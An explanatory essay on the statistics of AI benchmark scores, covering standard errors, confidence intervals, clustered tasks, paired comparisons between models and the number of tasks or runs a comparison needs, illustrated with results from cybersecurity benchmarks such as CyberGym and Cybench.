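Pick a task at random, give the agent one attempt, and record 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. If the agent passes with probability p, the average mark is p. A pass is 1 − p above that average, and a failure is p below it. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the average, is therefore:

p × (1 − p)² + (1 − p) × p² = p(1 − p)

When n marks are independent of each other, their variances add up, so the number of passes has a variance of n × p(1 − p). The pass rate is that number divided by n, which divides the variance by n². Taking the square root gives:

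standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

Evaluators don't know the true p, so they use the observed pass rate instead. With many tasks, about 95% of observed pass rates fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true p, so the usual 95% confidence interval is the observed pass rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

| Result | Standard error (points) | Usual 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview on CyberGym, 83% of 1,507 tasks | 1.0 | 81–85% |
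| Claude Mythos Preview on ExploitGym, 17.5% of 898 tasks | 1.3 | 15–20% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet on Cybench, 17.5% of 40 tasks | 6.0 | 6–29% |
| An invented agent, 50% of 40 tasks | 7.9 | 35–65% |

Both scores are 17.5%, but the one from Cybench is nearly five times as uncertain. Halving a standard error takes four times as many tasks, because it shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks.

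The standard error accounts only for chance, and other sources of error can be much larger. GLM-5.3 scored 85.3% on CyberGym, with a standard error of 0.9 points, but its score fell by 6.5 points when Ding and Wu counted only the passes that seemed to involve the intended bug.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting the standard error and the number of questions beside every score. Miller also advises evaluators to account for groups of related questions, run each question several times, compare models question by question, and calculate beforehand how many questions a comparison needs. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a later review of such methods, describes their adoption as uneven.

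### Separating the two kinds of luck

The p(1 − p) in the formula combines two kinds of luck: which tasks are in the benchmark, and how the agent happens to behave on each one. To separate them, let p_i be the agent's chance of solving task i, and let p be the average of these chances. Then:

p(1 − p) = Var(p_i) + the mean of p_i(1 − p_i)

Var(p_i) measures how much the agent's chances differ from task to task, and equals the mean of p_i² minus p². The other term, the mean of p_i(1 − p_i), measures how unpredictable the agent is on a typical task, and equals p minus the mean of p_i². The two terms add up to p − p², which is p(1 − p).

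These two terms are B, the variance between tasks, and W, the variance within tasks. As in the earlier formula, the variance of the score for n tasks with m runs each is B / n + W / (n × m).

Two hypothetical agents, Coin and Clockwork, attempt a benchmark of 40 tasks. Coin has a 50% chance of solving each task. Clockwork always solves the same 20 tasks and fails the other 20. If Coin also solves 20 tasks on its first run, the usual formula gives both agents a standard error of 7.9 percentage points, and no analysis of that single run can tell them apart.

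| | Coin | Clockwork |
|---|---|---|
| B (between tasks) | 0 | 0.25 |
| W (within tasks) | 0.25 | 0 |
| Standard error, same 40 tasks, one run | 7.9 points | 0 |
| Standard error, 40 new tasks, one run | 7.9 points | 7.9 points |
| Standard error, 40 new tasks, ten runs each | 2.5 points | 7.9 points |
| Chance of solving a random task within ten attempts | 99.9% | 50% |

The figures for new tasks assume that Clockwork can solve half of the tasks in the wider class. A second run would distinguish Coin from Clockwork, because Coin would repeat its earlier result on only about half the tasks and Clockwork would repeat it on all of them. The difference matters for security because, as the last row shows, an attacker with ten tries at each target would get into nearly all of them using Coin but only half using Clockwork.

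Real agents fall somewhere in between. Miller considers a case where the agent's chances of solving each task are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, which makes W twice as large as B. On 40 tasks, that agent's standard error would fall from 7.9 points with one run to 6.5 with two and 5.6 with four. More runs could never bring it below 4.6 points, because the choice of tasks would still add uncertainty.

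An evaluator with only one run can use results from other benchmarks to estimate how much the score would vary between runs. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that, in many evaluations, one simple family of curves describes well how the chance of success varies across tasks. (This Wang, who works at Meta, is not the Wang who led CyberGym.) Under those curves, the variance between tasks (B) equals the variance within tasks (W). A score of 50% on 40 tasks would then have a standard error of 5.6 points for repeated runs of the same tasks. That is only a rough guess for a hacking benchmark, since the data come largely from mathematics and programming.

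Evaluators who repeat a benchmark should keep the results for each task, because these give a more precise estimate of run-to-run variance than the total scores do. In a simulation by Meta's Wang with 100 tasks and five runs, the estimate from the five total scores had about 500 times the variance of the task-by-task estimate.

Miller advises against lowering a model's temperature to reduce luck. On a true-or-false question, a model that gives the right answer 60% of the time would then always be right, and one that gives it 40% of the time would always be wrong. In the case with evenly spread chances, this removes W but triples B, turning something like Coin into something like Clockwork, and the total variance is the same as for a single run at the normal temperature. In another of Miller's examples, the change also raises the expected score from 67% to 75%, so the evaluator is measuring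 a different agent.

It is also a mistake to count repeated attempts as separate tasks. In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, Milletarì and Kundu (2026) simulated an agent that made 20 attempts at each of 20 tasks and passed 48% of the time overall. Treating the 400 attempts as 400 tasks gives a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. The correct standard error is 2.0 points for the agent's average on those 20 tasks and 7.3 points for its average on the wider class of tasks.

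GPT-5.5's 94.1% on Cybench shows the same problem on a smaller scale. The score averages three attempts at each of 39 tasks. Treating the 117 attempts as separate tasks would give a standard error of 2.2 percentage points. But if GPT-5.5 nearly always gets the same result when it repeats a task, the extra attempts add little information, and the standard error for its pass rate on similar tasks is closer to 3.8 points.

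### These tasks or tasks like them

Evaluators disagree about whether the standard error should include B. It should if the benchmark's tasks represent a wider class of work, but not if only those tasks matter.

Miller treats the questions as a random sample from a much larger, unseen "super-population", because most evaluations are meant to measure an underlying skill. Wang at Meta argues more strongly for this view, saying that ignoring the choice of questions makes sense only in special cases, such as a driving theory test whose questions are public or a list of important unsolved problems. Terminal-Bench has fewer than 100 command-line tasks, and Wang calls its confidence intervals incorrect because they cover only random variation between runs.

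*Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures* (2026) is more favorable to the other view, holding that performance on the fixed set of problems is the right quantity to estimate when someone reports results on a published benchmark or compares two models on the same problems. Anyone repeating the evaluation would use the same problems, so differences in their difficulty aren't a source of error.

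Both positions are right, but for different uses of a score. A company that wants to know whether an agent can exploit the 30 known flaws in its own product should leave B out, because that list is fixed. A government that wants to know whether a model could break into hospitals should keep B in, since it cares about networks that no benchmark contains. Most public discussion of pass rates is about what a model can do in general, which also requires B.

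Under NIST's guidance, evaluators can choose whether to measure performance on a benchmark's own questions or on the wider class of questions, but they should state which. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) tested 22 language models on three general benchmarks in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*. According to NIST's summary, some pairs of models may differ significantly on a benchmark's own questions but not on the wider class. The usual single-run standard error is valid for the wider class but too large for the benchmark's own questions, because it includes B.

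Keller and colleagues also tried a generalized linear mixed model, which uses all the results to estimate each language model's ability and each question's difficulty together. It gave narrower intervals for the wider class than simple averages did. The method requires more assumptions about the data, though evaluators can check some of them. It also needs results from several models, which a developer testing a single new model may not have.

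Including B gives a valid result only if the tasks resemble a random sample of the wider class, and hardly any cybersecurity benchmark is built that way. CyberGym's bugs are mostly memory errors that a fuzzer found, developers described clearly and researchers could reproduce. The interval of 81–85% for Mythos Preview might apply to more bugs of that kind, but it doesn't show how the model would do on website flaws. Milletarì and Kundu point out that extra attempts can't correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks.

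One CyberGym result does come from a random sample. GPT-5 solved 22.0% of 300 tasks drawn from the full 1,507, and the usual formula gives a standard error of 2.4 points. This slightly overstates the uncertainty about GPT-5's score on the full set, because the sample includes a fifth of the tasks, which cuts the variance due to task choice by a fifth. The standard error is therefore between 2.1 and 2.4 points, depending on how much of the variance comes from differences between runs. Running all 1,507 tasks would have eliminated the variance due to task choice, as running every task does for any fixed benchmark.

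### Small benchmarks and scores near 100%

The usual interval relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results follows a bell curve. In *Position*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue that evaluators shouldn't use this interval when they have fewer than a few hundred tasks. They simulated tens of thousands of small evaluations with known true success rates. With 100 tasks, the usual 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the observed results, also produced intervals that missed the true rate too often on small sets.

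The usual formula fails most obviously at the extremes. If an agent passes every task, p(1 − p) is zero, so the interval has no width and a perfect score on five tasks looks as certain as one on 5,000. Just below a perfect score, the interval can extend past 100%, as it does with 37 passes on 40 tasks.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson's interval or a simple Bayesian one. Both require little more than the number of passes and the number of tasks. The usual interval extends equally far above and below the observed score, using a standard error calculated from that score. Wilson's interval includes every possible true rate that is within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score, using a standard error calculated from that possible rate.

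For an agent that solves 36 of 40 tasks, the usual interval runs from 81% to 99%, and Wilson's from 77% to 96%. If the true rate were 78%, the standard error would be 6.5 points, and the observed 90% would be less than two standard errors away, so Wilson's interval includes 78%. The usual interval excludes it because it uses the standard error at 90%, which is only 4.7 points. The usual interval does include 99%, even though results at that true rate would vary so little that a score of 90% would be extremely unlikely.

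| Result | Usual | Wilson | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented agent, 36 of 40 tasks | 81–99% | 77–96% | 76–97% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet on Cybench, 7 of 40 tasks | 6–29% | 9–32% | 7–33% |
| GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones, 3 of 10 runs | 2–58% | 11–60% | 7–65% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones, 0 of 10 runs | 0–0% | 0–28% | 0–31% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, 12 of 12 runs | 100–100% | 76–100% | 74–100% |

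The exact, or Clopper–Pearson, interval comes directly from the probability of each number of passes. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on Zero Energy were 73.5%, it would succeed 12 times in a row with probability 0.735¹², or about 2.5%. A 95% interval allows 2.5% at each end, so the lower bound is about 73.5%. The exact method guarantees at least 95% coverage, but Bowyer and colleagues consider it wider than necessary in practice.

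Each of the two range rows describes repeated attempts at a single network, so its interval covers only variation between runs. Opus 4.6 failed all ten attempts at The Last Ones, but that result is compatible with a true success rate of more than one in four, so it doesn't show that the model is unable to complete the range.

Bowyer and colleagues' simulations favour the Bayesian method because they generate data using its starting assumption, that every success rate is equally likely. In additional tests where that assumption was wrong, the Bayesian intervals still generally covered the true rate at least as often as the usual intervals, especially with few tasks.

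Bowyer and colleagues disagree with Miller less than they seem to. Miller uses the central limit theorem for evaluations with many questions, although one worked example has only 164. On CyberGym, Wilson's interval and the usual one differ by about a tenth of a percentage point. Bowyer and colleagues don't say exactly how many tasks make the usual method safe. They argue that the alternatives are about as easy to use and no worse on large benchmarks, so an evaluator never has to decide whether a benchmark is large enough.

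Some evaluators already use Wilson's intervals. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026), an audit of agent benchmarks, uses them throughout because many of its task sets are small and many of its rates are close to zero.

One argument for tiny benchmarks is that their tasks are too hard to pass by guessing. Wang at Meta accepts that a single success can be convincing when nobody expected any, such as a solution to a famous unsolved problem. But Wang argues that the normal statistical standards apply again once agents have had some successes.

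### Tasks that come in groups

These formulas all assume that tasks are independent draws from the wider class, but many benchmarks take several tasks from the same source. Wang and colleagues list 103 CyberGym tasks from binutils (a set of programming tools), 88 from Ghostscript (a document program) and 69 from FFmpeg. The ten projects with the most tasks, out of 188, account for 564 of the 1,507 tasks, or 37%.

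Knowing how to build a valid font file helps a model on all 35 tasks from HarfBuzz, and most of them are hard without that knowledge. The 35 results therefore contain less information about the model's general ability than 35 results from different projects would.

The usual correction multiplies the standard error by:

√(1 + (g − 1) × ρ)

Here g is the number of tasks per group and ρ (rho) measures how alike the results within a group are. If ρ is 0, results from the same group are no more alike than results from different groups, and the standard error doesn't change. If ρ is 1, every task in a group gives the same result, so the whole group gives only as much information as one task.

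The value of ρ varies widely between benchmarks. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured it at about 0.74 on a set of school mathematics problems that includes many versions of each question template. The score typically varied by 2.7 points when Qiu drew 100 problems from 100 different templates, and by 9.2 points when the 100 problems came from only ten. The usual interval stayed about as wide, so the share of intervals that contained the true score fell from 99% to 51%.

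SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, is a closer match for CyberGym because its tasks come from real software projects. Its ρ was only about 0.04, but 40 tasks from two projects still gave about as precise a pass rate as 26 tasks chosen at random from the whole set.

If results within a CyberGym project were as correlated as those within a SWE-bench project, the correction would still matter, because CyberGym has many tasks per project. Allowing for unequal project sizes, the average task shares its project with about 31 others. The standard error of Mythos Preview's 83% would rise from 1.0 to about 1.4 points, as if the benchmark had about 700 independent tasks. This figure is hypothetical, because the within-project correlation, ρ, depends on both the model and the benchmark. On SWE-bench, ρ mostly ranged from 0.007 to 0.073 across the AI systems in Qiu's study.

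Evaluators with task-by-task results can calculate a clustered standard error, as Miller recommends, instead of borrowing ρ from another benchmark. The calculation includes every pair of tasks in the same group, and the variance increases when their results tend to fall on the same side of the average. On three language and mathematics benchmarks, the clustered standard error was between 1.1 and 3 times the usual one.

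This method works poorly with few groups. Qiu tested a similar method, which resamples whole projects, on 40 SWE-bench tasks from two projects. Its 95% intervals contained the true score only 53% of the time, and with one project they never did. Bowyer and colleagues also found that clustered standard errors were unreliable on small simulated benchmarks. CyberGym's 188 projects are probably enough, but Cybench draws its 40 tasks from only four competitions. All 41 of ExploitBench's bugs are in one program, V8, so its results can't show how much a model's success varies between programs. Qiu instead estimates ρ from earlier evaluations and uses it to widen the usual interval. The widened intervals contained the true score 93% to 98% of the time for ordinary pass rates, but they weren't reliable for pass@16.

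Grouping by project makes no difference if the reader cares only about the fixed tasks, unless a problem such as a server failure affects many attempts at once. It matters less if the reader cares about future bugs in the same 188 projects, because those projects are then the whole population rather than a sample.

Milletarì and Kundu extend the split into B and W to three-level benchmarks, where attempts are grouped into tasks and tasks into scenarios. In their framework, each level adds its own variance, which shrinks only when the evaluator adds more units at that level or above. Adding tasks to the same scenarios therefore doesn't reduce the variance that comes from having too few scenarios.

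They apply this to an AI agent that does simulated office work in five business settings, with about 100 tasks in each. Its pass rate averaged 52% and ranged from 46% in consulting to 64% in retail. For new tasks in the same five settings, their figures imply a standard error of about 1.5 points on the average. For business settings in general, the scores imply a standard error of about 3.3 points, which is a rough estimate because there are only five of them.

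## Whether two models really differ

OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) describes GPT-5.5-Cyber's 85.6% on CyberGym as the highest score the company had measured from a single model. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.5-Cyber outperformed Claude Mythos 5, which scored 83.8%.

Both figures match the companies' own pages. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5 says the 83.8% comes from one attempt at each of the 1,507 tasks, with safeguards off. OpenAI doesn't give the number of tasks or attempts behind GPT-5.5-Cyber's 85.6%. If it also made one attempt at each of the 1,507 tasks, GPT-5.5-Cyber solved 1,290 and Mythos 5 solved 1,263, a difference of 27 tasks.

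### The gap and its standard error

When two scores are independent, the variance of the gap between them is the sum of their variances. The standard errors here are 0.90 and 0.95 points, so:

standard error of the gap = √(0.90² + 0.95²) ≈ 1.3 points

The gap of 1.8 points is therefore about 1.4 standard errors. Statisticians usually express this as a p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large, in either direction, if the two agents were equally good. Here p is 0.17, so chance alone would produce such a gap about one time in six. By convention, a difference is "significant at the 5% level" if p is below 0.05, which here would require a gap of about 2.6 points.

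The models may still differ, because the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from −0.8 to +4.4 points. GPT-5.5-Cyber could be slightly worse than Mythos 5 or more than four points better. To claim that two models are practically equal, an evaluator should decide beforehand what size of gap is too small to matter, then show that the whole interval lies within that margin. With a margin of 3 points, this comparison would not support the claim.

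OpenAI also reported 81.8% for the ordinary GPT-5.5. The Cyber version scored 3.8 points higher, a difference of 2.8 standard errors, which gives a p-value of about 0.005 under the same assumptions. The evidence that the Cyber version is better than the ordinary GPT-5.5 is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it is better than Anthropic's model.

### Comparing task by task

The calculation above treats the two models as if they had attempted separate sets of tasks, but they attempted the same ones. If CyberGym happens to contain unusually easy bugs, both scores rise and the gap hardly changes. Comparing the results task by task removes the effect of this shared luck.

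McNemar's test (1947) checks whether two models differ on pass-or-fail results from the same tasks. It uses only the discordant tasks, which one model solved and the other didn't, because the rest add nothing to the gap between the models. If the models are equally good, each is equally likely to be the one that solved a given discordant task.

*Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives a small example, comparing two methods on 20 tasks. Both methods solve the same seven tasks and fail the same four. Of the other nine, the new method solves eight and the old one solves one. Nine fair coin tosses would split at least this unevenly in 20 of 512 possible outcomes, so p is 0.039. A test that ignored the pairing and compared only the totals, 15 of 20 and 8 of 20, would give 0.054.

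With more tasks, a bell curve approximates the coin tosses well. If b tasks favour the first model and c favour the second, the lead in standard errors is:

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

A result is significant at the 5% level when z is above 1.96 or below −1.96. For the CyberGym comparison, b − c is 27, so the difference is significant only if b + c is less than (27 / 1.96)², or about 190. The exact coin-toss calculation lowers that limit to about 175.

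| Discordant tasks | Only GPT-5.5-Cyber solved | Only Mythos 5 solved | p, usual version | p, exact version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 63 | 36 | 0.007 | 0.009 |
| 149 | 88 | 61 | 0.027 | 0.033 |
| 189 | 108 | 81 | 0.0495 | 0.059 |
| 249 | 138 | 111 | 0.087 | 0.099 |
| 391 | 209 | 182 | 0.17 | 0.19 |

Every row is consistent with the published scores. GPT-5.5-Cyber failed 217 tasks and Mythos 5 failed 244, so the number of discordant tasks could be anywhere from 27, if Mythos 5 failed every task that GPT-5.5-Cyber failed, to 461, if they never failed the same task. The p-value would be far below one in a million with 27 discordant tasks and about 0.2 with 461.

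The last row shows what to expect if the two models' successes were unrelated. It gives the same p-value as the calculation that ignored pairing, because ignoring pairing amounts to assuming that the models agree no more often than chance.

Models usually agree more than that. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) reports 40 comparisons between five small open models on general-purpose tests. The unpaired method typically needed 2.15 times as many questions as the paired one (range 1.33 to 5.39). If GPT-5.5-Cyber and Mythos 5 agreed as much as the typical pair in that study, they would have about 182 discordant tasks. The usual version of the test would then give a p-value of 0.045 and the exact version 0.054, on opposite sides of the 0.05 threshold. Agents hacking real software may well agree less than the models in that study, because chance variation between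 runs creates disagreements even between identical agents.

The companies could settle the question by publishing whether each model passed or failed each of the 1,507 tasks. These results would contain no exploits or transcripts, and anyone could use them to compare a new model with an old one without paying to run the old one again. Miller recommends that reports comparing models include the standard error of the task-by-task differences and the correlation between the models' scores, but a developer can calculate these only if it has both models' results for each task.

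When two models both score near 100%, their totals alone are sometimes enough to show that they differ. Anthropic also recorded how often each model made the CyberGym program crash, whether or not the crash came from the intended bug. Mythos 5 did so in 99.4% of tasks and the older Mythos Preview in 97.1%, so they missed about 9 and 44 tasks respectively. At most 53 tasks can therefore be discordant, meaning that only one of the models succeeded. Mythos 5 leads by 35 tasks, which is 4.8 standard errors even if all 53 are discordant. On the official measure, Mythos 5 leads by only about 11 tasks (83.8% against 83.1%), which would be significant only if about 31 or fewer tasks were discordant. Anthropic calls those two scores comparable.

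McNemar's test assumes that tasks are independent, so related tasks can make a lead look more certain than it is. Kotawala examined a test of 12,032 questions in 14 subjects, on which two neighbouring models were 6.6 points apart. About 430 independent questions would have been enough to detect that gap reliably. After accounting for the grouping by subject, Kotawala estimated that it would take about 13,600, because the gap came largely from a few subjects. A 27-task lead on CyberGym could similarly come from one or two of its 188 software projects, which only task-level results would show.

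### When there are only a few runs

Runs on a cyber range can't be paired in this way, since one model's fourth run has no connection to another's. Ten runs are also too few for the bell curve to be reliable. Fisher's exact test works here. It keeps the total number of successes fixed and calculates how often dealing them out at random among all the runs would produce a split between the models at least as unlikely as the real one.

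If one agent succeeds in 3 of 10 runs and another in 2 of 10, the five successes are split as evenly as possible. A two-sided Fisher's exact test therefore gives p = 1, so the result is no evidence of a difference.

| Comparison | Successes | p |
|---|---|---|
| Two invented agents | 3 of 10 and 2 of 10 | 1.00 |
| Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, newer and first versions | 6 of 10 and 3 of 10 | 0.37 |
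| First version of Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, same range | 3 of 10 and 0 of 10 | 0.21 |
| Two invented agents | 5 of 10 and 0 of 10 | 0.03 |
| Two invented agents | 12 of 12 and 0 of 12 | 0.0000007 |

With ten runs each, a model has to succeed at least five times to be significantly ahead of one that never does. The difference in the third row is therefore not significant, even though Mythos Preview was the first model to complete that range, because ten failures don't show that Opus 4.6 never could. Mythos Preview was also ahead on the number of steps completed, which Fisher's test on complete runs doesn't include.

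AISI later tested early versions of Mythos 5 and reported the results in Anthropic's system card. Mythos 5 completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, the same as the newer Mythos Preview. No model finished a harder range called Doing Life. Mythos 5 reached step 21 of 23 more consistently than any other model there, but Mythos Preview completed slightly more steps on average. AISI concluded that the two performed similarly, which seems fair because the differences were small and favored different models.

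The results on Zero Energy are much clearer. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, while AISI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Even two failed attempts by Sol would give a p-value of 0.011, and three would give 0.002. This shows that Astra is better at breaking into Zero Energy under AISI's conditions, but not which model is better on other networks.

### How to read error bars

The difference between two models can be statistically significant even when their error bars overlap, so the overlap check that readers often use can mislead them. The 95% intervals for GPT-5.5-Cyber (83.8% to 87.4%) and Mythos 5 (81.9% to 85.7%) overlap by almost 2 points. But if the models had only 99 discordant tasks, meaning tasks that just one of them solved, the difference would be significant, with a p-value below 0.01.

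Checking whether two 95% confidence intervals overlap is a poor test of whether the models differ, even when the results aren't paired. Two intervals of equal length just touch when the gap between the scores is 3.92 times the standard error of one score. But the standard error of the gap is only 1.41 times that of one score, because the two scores are unlikely to be wrong by a large amount in opposite directions. The gap is therefore 2.77 of its own standard errors, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.006. This makes separate intervals good evidence of a difference, but the models may still differ if their intervals overlap.

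Many charts mislead in the opposite way by using shorter bars that extend only one standard error in each direction. Arawjo (2026) explains in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* that such a bar has only about a 68% chance of containing the true value, but readers tend to treat that as nearly certain. When two such bars just touch, p is about 0.16. On CyberGym, they would run from 84.7% to 86.5% for GPT-5.5-Cyber and from 82.9% to 84.8% for Mythos 5. These bars barely overlap, so a chart would make GPT-5.5-Cyber's lead look convincing.

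Arawjo also found that developers often fail to say what their error bars show. Anthropic labelled one set as "computed by bootstrap sampling within problems", without stating whether the bars were standard errors or confidence intervals. Resampling attempts within each problem would normally also leave out the uncertainty from the choice of problems. Arawjo recommends clearly labelled 95% intervals, preferably with colour that fades beyond the ends, because a hard edge encourages readers to treat values as either possible or impossible. For a claim about two models, it is simpler still to plot the difference between their scores with an interval around it.

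### The top of a long list

At a 5% significance level, about one in 20 comparisons of equally good models will show a significant difference by chance. Ten models make 45 pairs, so if all ten were equally good, about two pairs would appear to differ significantly.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides 0.05 by the number of comparisons. The Decoder's table lists CyberGym scores for five models, which make ten pairs, so a reader comparing all of them should require a p-value below 0.005. GPT-5.5-Cyber's 27-task lead over Mythos 5 would then be significant only if there were fewer than about 93 discordant tasks. Holm's method is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of comparisons, the next smallest with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. A reader who chose a single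 comparison before seeing any scores doesn't need either correction.

In Kotawala's 40 comparisons, the Bonferroni correction roughly doubled the number of questions needed to detect a given gap. Kotawala calls a gap "resolved" if the test has enough questions to detect a gap of that size 80% of the time. Eleven of the 40 gaps were unresolved without the correction, including all seven gaps of 2 points or less, and 14 were unresolved with it.

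The top score in a ranking also tends to be too high. Suppose ten agents all have a true success rate of 84% on tasks like CyberGym's, and each makes one run of 1,507 tasks. If their results are independent, the highest score will, purely by luck, be about 1.5 points above the true rate on average, and about half a point ahead of the second. The effect is smaller when the agents all attempt the same tasks, because an easy batch raises all the scores together, but it doesn't disappear.

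Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) measured it in *SOTA or Luck?* using SWE-bench Verified, where 173 entries had attempted 500 programming tasks. They repeatedly drew a random sample of 268 tasks, ranked all the entries by their scores on it, and checked how far the winner's score on the sample exceeded its score on all 500. After adjusting for the smaller sample, they estimated that luck had raised the top score of 79.2% by 0.9 percentage points.

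The top score on that leaderboard rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of the increases were smaller than 0.9 points. Xu and colleagues put 13 entries in the leading group because the tasks couldn't reliably separate them. Their estimates for 14 benchmarks ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points, and the largest was for a set of only 50 tasks.

They checked the method by ranking models on half of a benchmark's tasks and scoring the winner on the other half. The winner's two scores differed by 2.4 points on average, and the correction reduced the difference to 0.7. The correction doesn't account for other kinds of selection, such as a developer testing several setups and publishing only the best result.

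### How many tasks a comparison needs

An evaluator can estimate in advance how many tasks a comparison requires. Let δ be the smallest gap worth detecting and d the share of tasks expected to be discordant, both as fractions. To detect that gap 80% of the time at the 5% level, the number of tasks should be about:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − δ²) / δ²

The 1.96 is the number of standard errors required for significance. Adding 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning that 80% of tests will reach significance when the true gap is δ.

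For a 2-point gap with 15% of tasks discordant, n is 7.85 × (0.15 − 0.0004) / 0.0004, or about 2,900 tasks, nearly twice as many as CyberGym has.

| Gap to detect | 10% discordant | 15% discordant | 25% discordant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 7,800 | 11,800 | 19,600 |
| 2 points | 2,000 | 2,900 | 4,900 |
| 3 points | 860 | 1,300 | 2,200 |
| 5 points | 310 | 460 | 780 |

If one model passes and the other fails on 15% of CyberGym's 1,507 tasks, a test would detect a true 2-point gap in their pass rates only about half the time. It would reliably detect gaps of about 2.8 points or more. On Cybench's 40 tasks, if the models' results differ on 25% of tasks, the gap would have to be about 20 points to be reliably detected.

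Evaluators can easily get these calculations wrong with standard software. Kotawala tried five formulas and tools on a comparison between scores of 65% and 60%, where the correct answer was 1,028 tasks. With three of them, a common shortcut for paired data gave 515 because they calculated something slightly different from what the shortcut assumes, though their own results were correct.

An evaluator who doesn't fix the number of tasks in advance, but checks the result after every batch and stops as soon as p falls below 0.05, will find a difference between equally capable models more than 5% of the time. Special tests allow for repeated checking but need more data. In Kotawala's example with 12,032 questions, one such test needed about 2.15 times as many questions as an ordinary one. AISI's tool optstop ends an evaluation when its estimates are precise or stable enough. Stopping when the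 estimates are precise enough is less likely to favour one model than stopping when that model is ahead.

### More tasks or more runs

Adding runs is often easier than adding tasks. Suppose each model attempts each of n tasks m times. Let W₁ and W₂ be the two models' average variances between runs of the same task, and let V measure how much the difference between their chances of success varies from task to task. The standard error of the gap is then:

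√((V + (W₁ + W₂) / m) / n)

As with a single score, more runs reduce only the part due to W₁ and W₂. V counts only if the question is about similar tasks in general, and then only more tasks can reduce its effect.

Kotawala writes that no statistical test is needed when the question is only about the benchmark's own tasks, because the gap on those tasks is a fixed number. This is true only if each model gives the same answers on every run.

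In Miller's example with 198 questions, the smallest gap that the comparison could detect 80% of the time was 13.2 points with one run per question and 7.5 with ten. The example contains a small arithmetic error, because a correlation of 0.5 between the models makes V equal to 1/12, not 1/9. With the correct value, the figures are about 12.9 and 6.8 points, and no number of runs could bring the detectable gap below 5.7.

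How much extra runs help depends on why the models disagree. Suppose one agent passes and the other fails on 15% of CyberGym's tasks. If this happens because both agents solve the same hard bugs only some of the time, repeating the test will remove most of the noise. If one agent consistently solves font bugs and the other consistently solves video bugs, a hundred more runs will give the same disagreements.

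Anthropic's Firefox 147 test has many runs but few tasks. Each model makes five attempts to build an exploit from each of 50 groups of crashes in an old version of the browser. Mythos 5 succeeded in 221 of 250 attempts (88.4%) and Mythos Preview in 70.8%. If all the attempts were independent, that gap would be five standard errors. If the five attempts at each group always had the same result, each model would effectively have only 50 independent attempts, and the gap would be 2.2 standard errors, which is still significant.

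The number of separate problems could be even smaller, however. The model can look through all the crashes and choose the most promising, so many of its exploits may rely on the same few bugs. The test would then be good evidence that Mythos 5 is more reliable at exploiting those bugs, but it would provide little evidence of how the model compares on others.

### What a significance test can't settle

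With enough tasks, even a trivial gap becomes statistically significant. If exactly one of two models passed on 15% of 100,000 tasks, a lead of a quarter of a percentage point would be significant, though few buyers would choose a security tool because of it. A gap can also be real without reflecting the skill the benchmark is meant to measure. Ding and Wu judged that 99 of GLM-5.3's CyberGym passes were not shown to involve the right bug, which is nearly four times the number of tasks that separate GPT-5.5-Cyber from Mythos 5.

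A difference that isn't statistically significant can still matter. If one model completes an attack in three of ten runs and another in none of ten, the p-value is 0.21, but a developer deciding whether the first model needs tighter security shouldn't wait for more successes to bring it below 0.05. That threshold limits false alarms, and here a missed danger could do much more harm than a false alarm.

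A statistical test also cannot separate the model's effect from that of the conditions in which it ran. Anthropic and OpenAI each tested their own model, and neither CyberGym report gives enough detail about budgets and harnesses to rule out a difference in setup. Task-level results would show whether one company's complete system beat the other's by more than luck, but not whether the model caused the difference.

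A significance test can indicate a difference between models even when both scores come from the same one. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has ExploitGym scores of 13.4% from May and 25.95% from June, which are nearly seven standard errors apart. Anyone who ran the test on these scores as if they came from two models would conclude with near certainty that the second model was better.

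## What happens when the same test is repeated

Only repeated runs can show how much an unchanged agent's score varies on the same tasks. To measure this variation, Bjarnason and colleagues collected 60,000 attempts at the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent repairs a reported problem in real software and automated tests check the repair. They ran three openly available models (Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview and Devstral-2) in two harnesses, nano-agent and R2E-Gym, at two temperature settings. Each of the 12 combinations attempted the full set ten times.

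### Ten runs of 500 tasks

The best and worst of the ten runs were between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points apart, depending on the combination. The standard deviation, the typical distance between one run's score and the average, ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. The standard deviation is a better measure of spread than the gap between best and worst, which tends to grow as runs are added.

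With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, two runs of an unchanged agent will differ by 2 points or more about a third of the time. A developer who tests an old and a new version once each could easily report a 2-point improvement from a change that had no effect.

To detect a true gap of δ between two agents 80% of the time, when each has a standard deviation of σ, the number of runs per agent should be about:

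runs = 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ / δ)²

If the standard deviation between runs is 1.5 points, it takes 9 runs to establish a 2-point gap on these 500 tasks and 36 runs to establish a 1-point gap.

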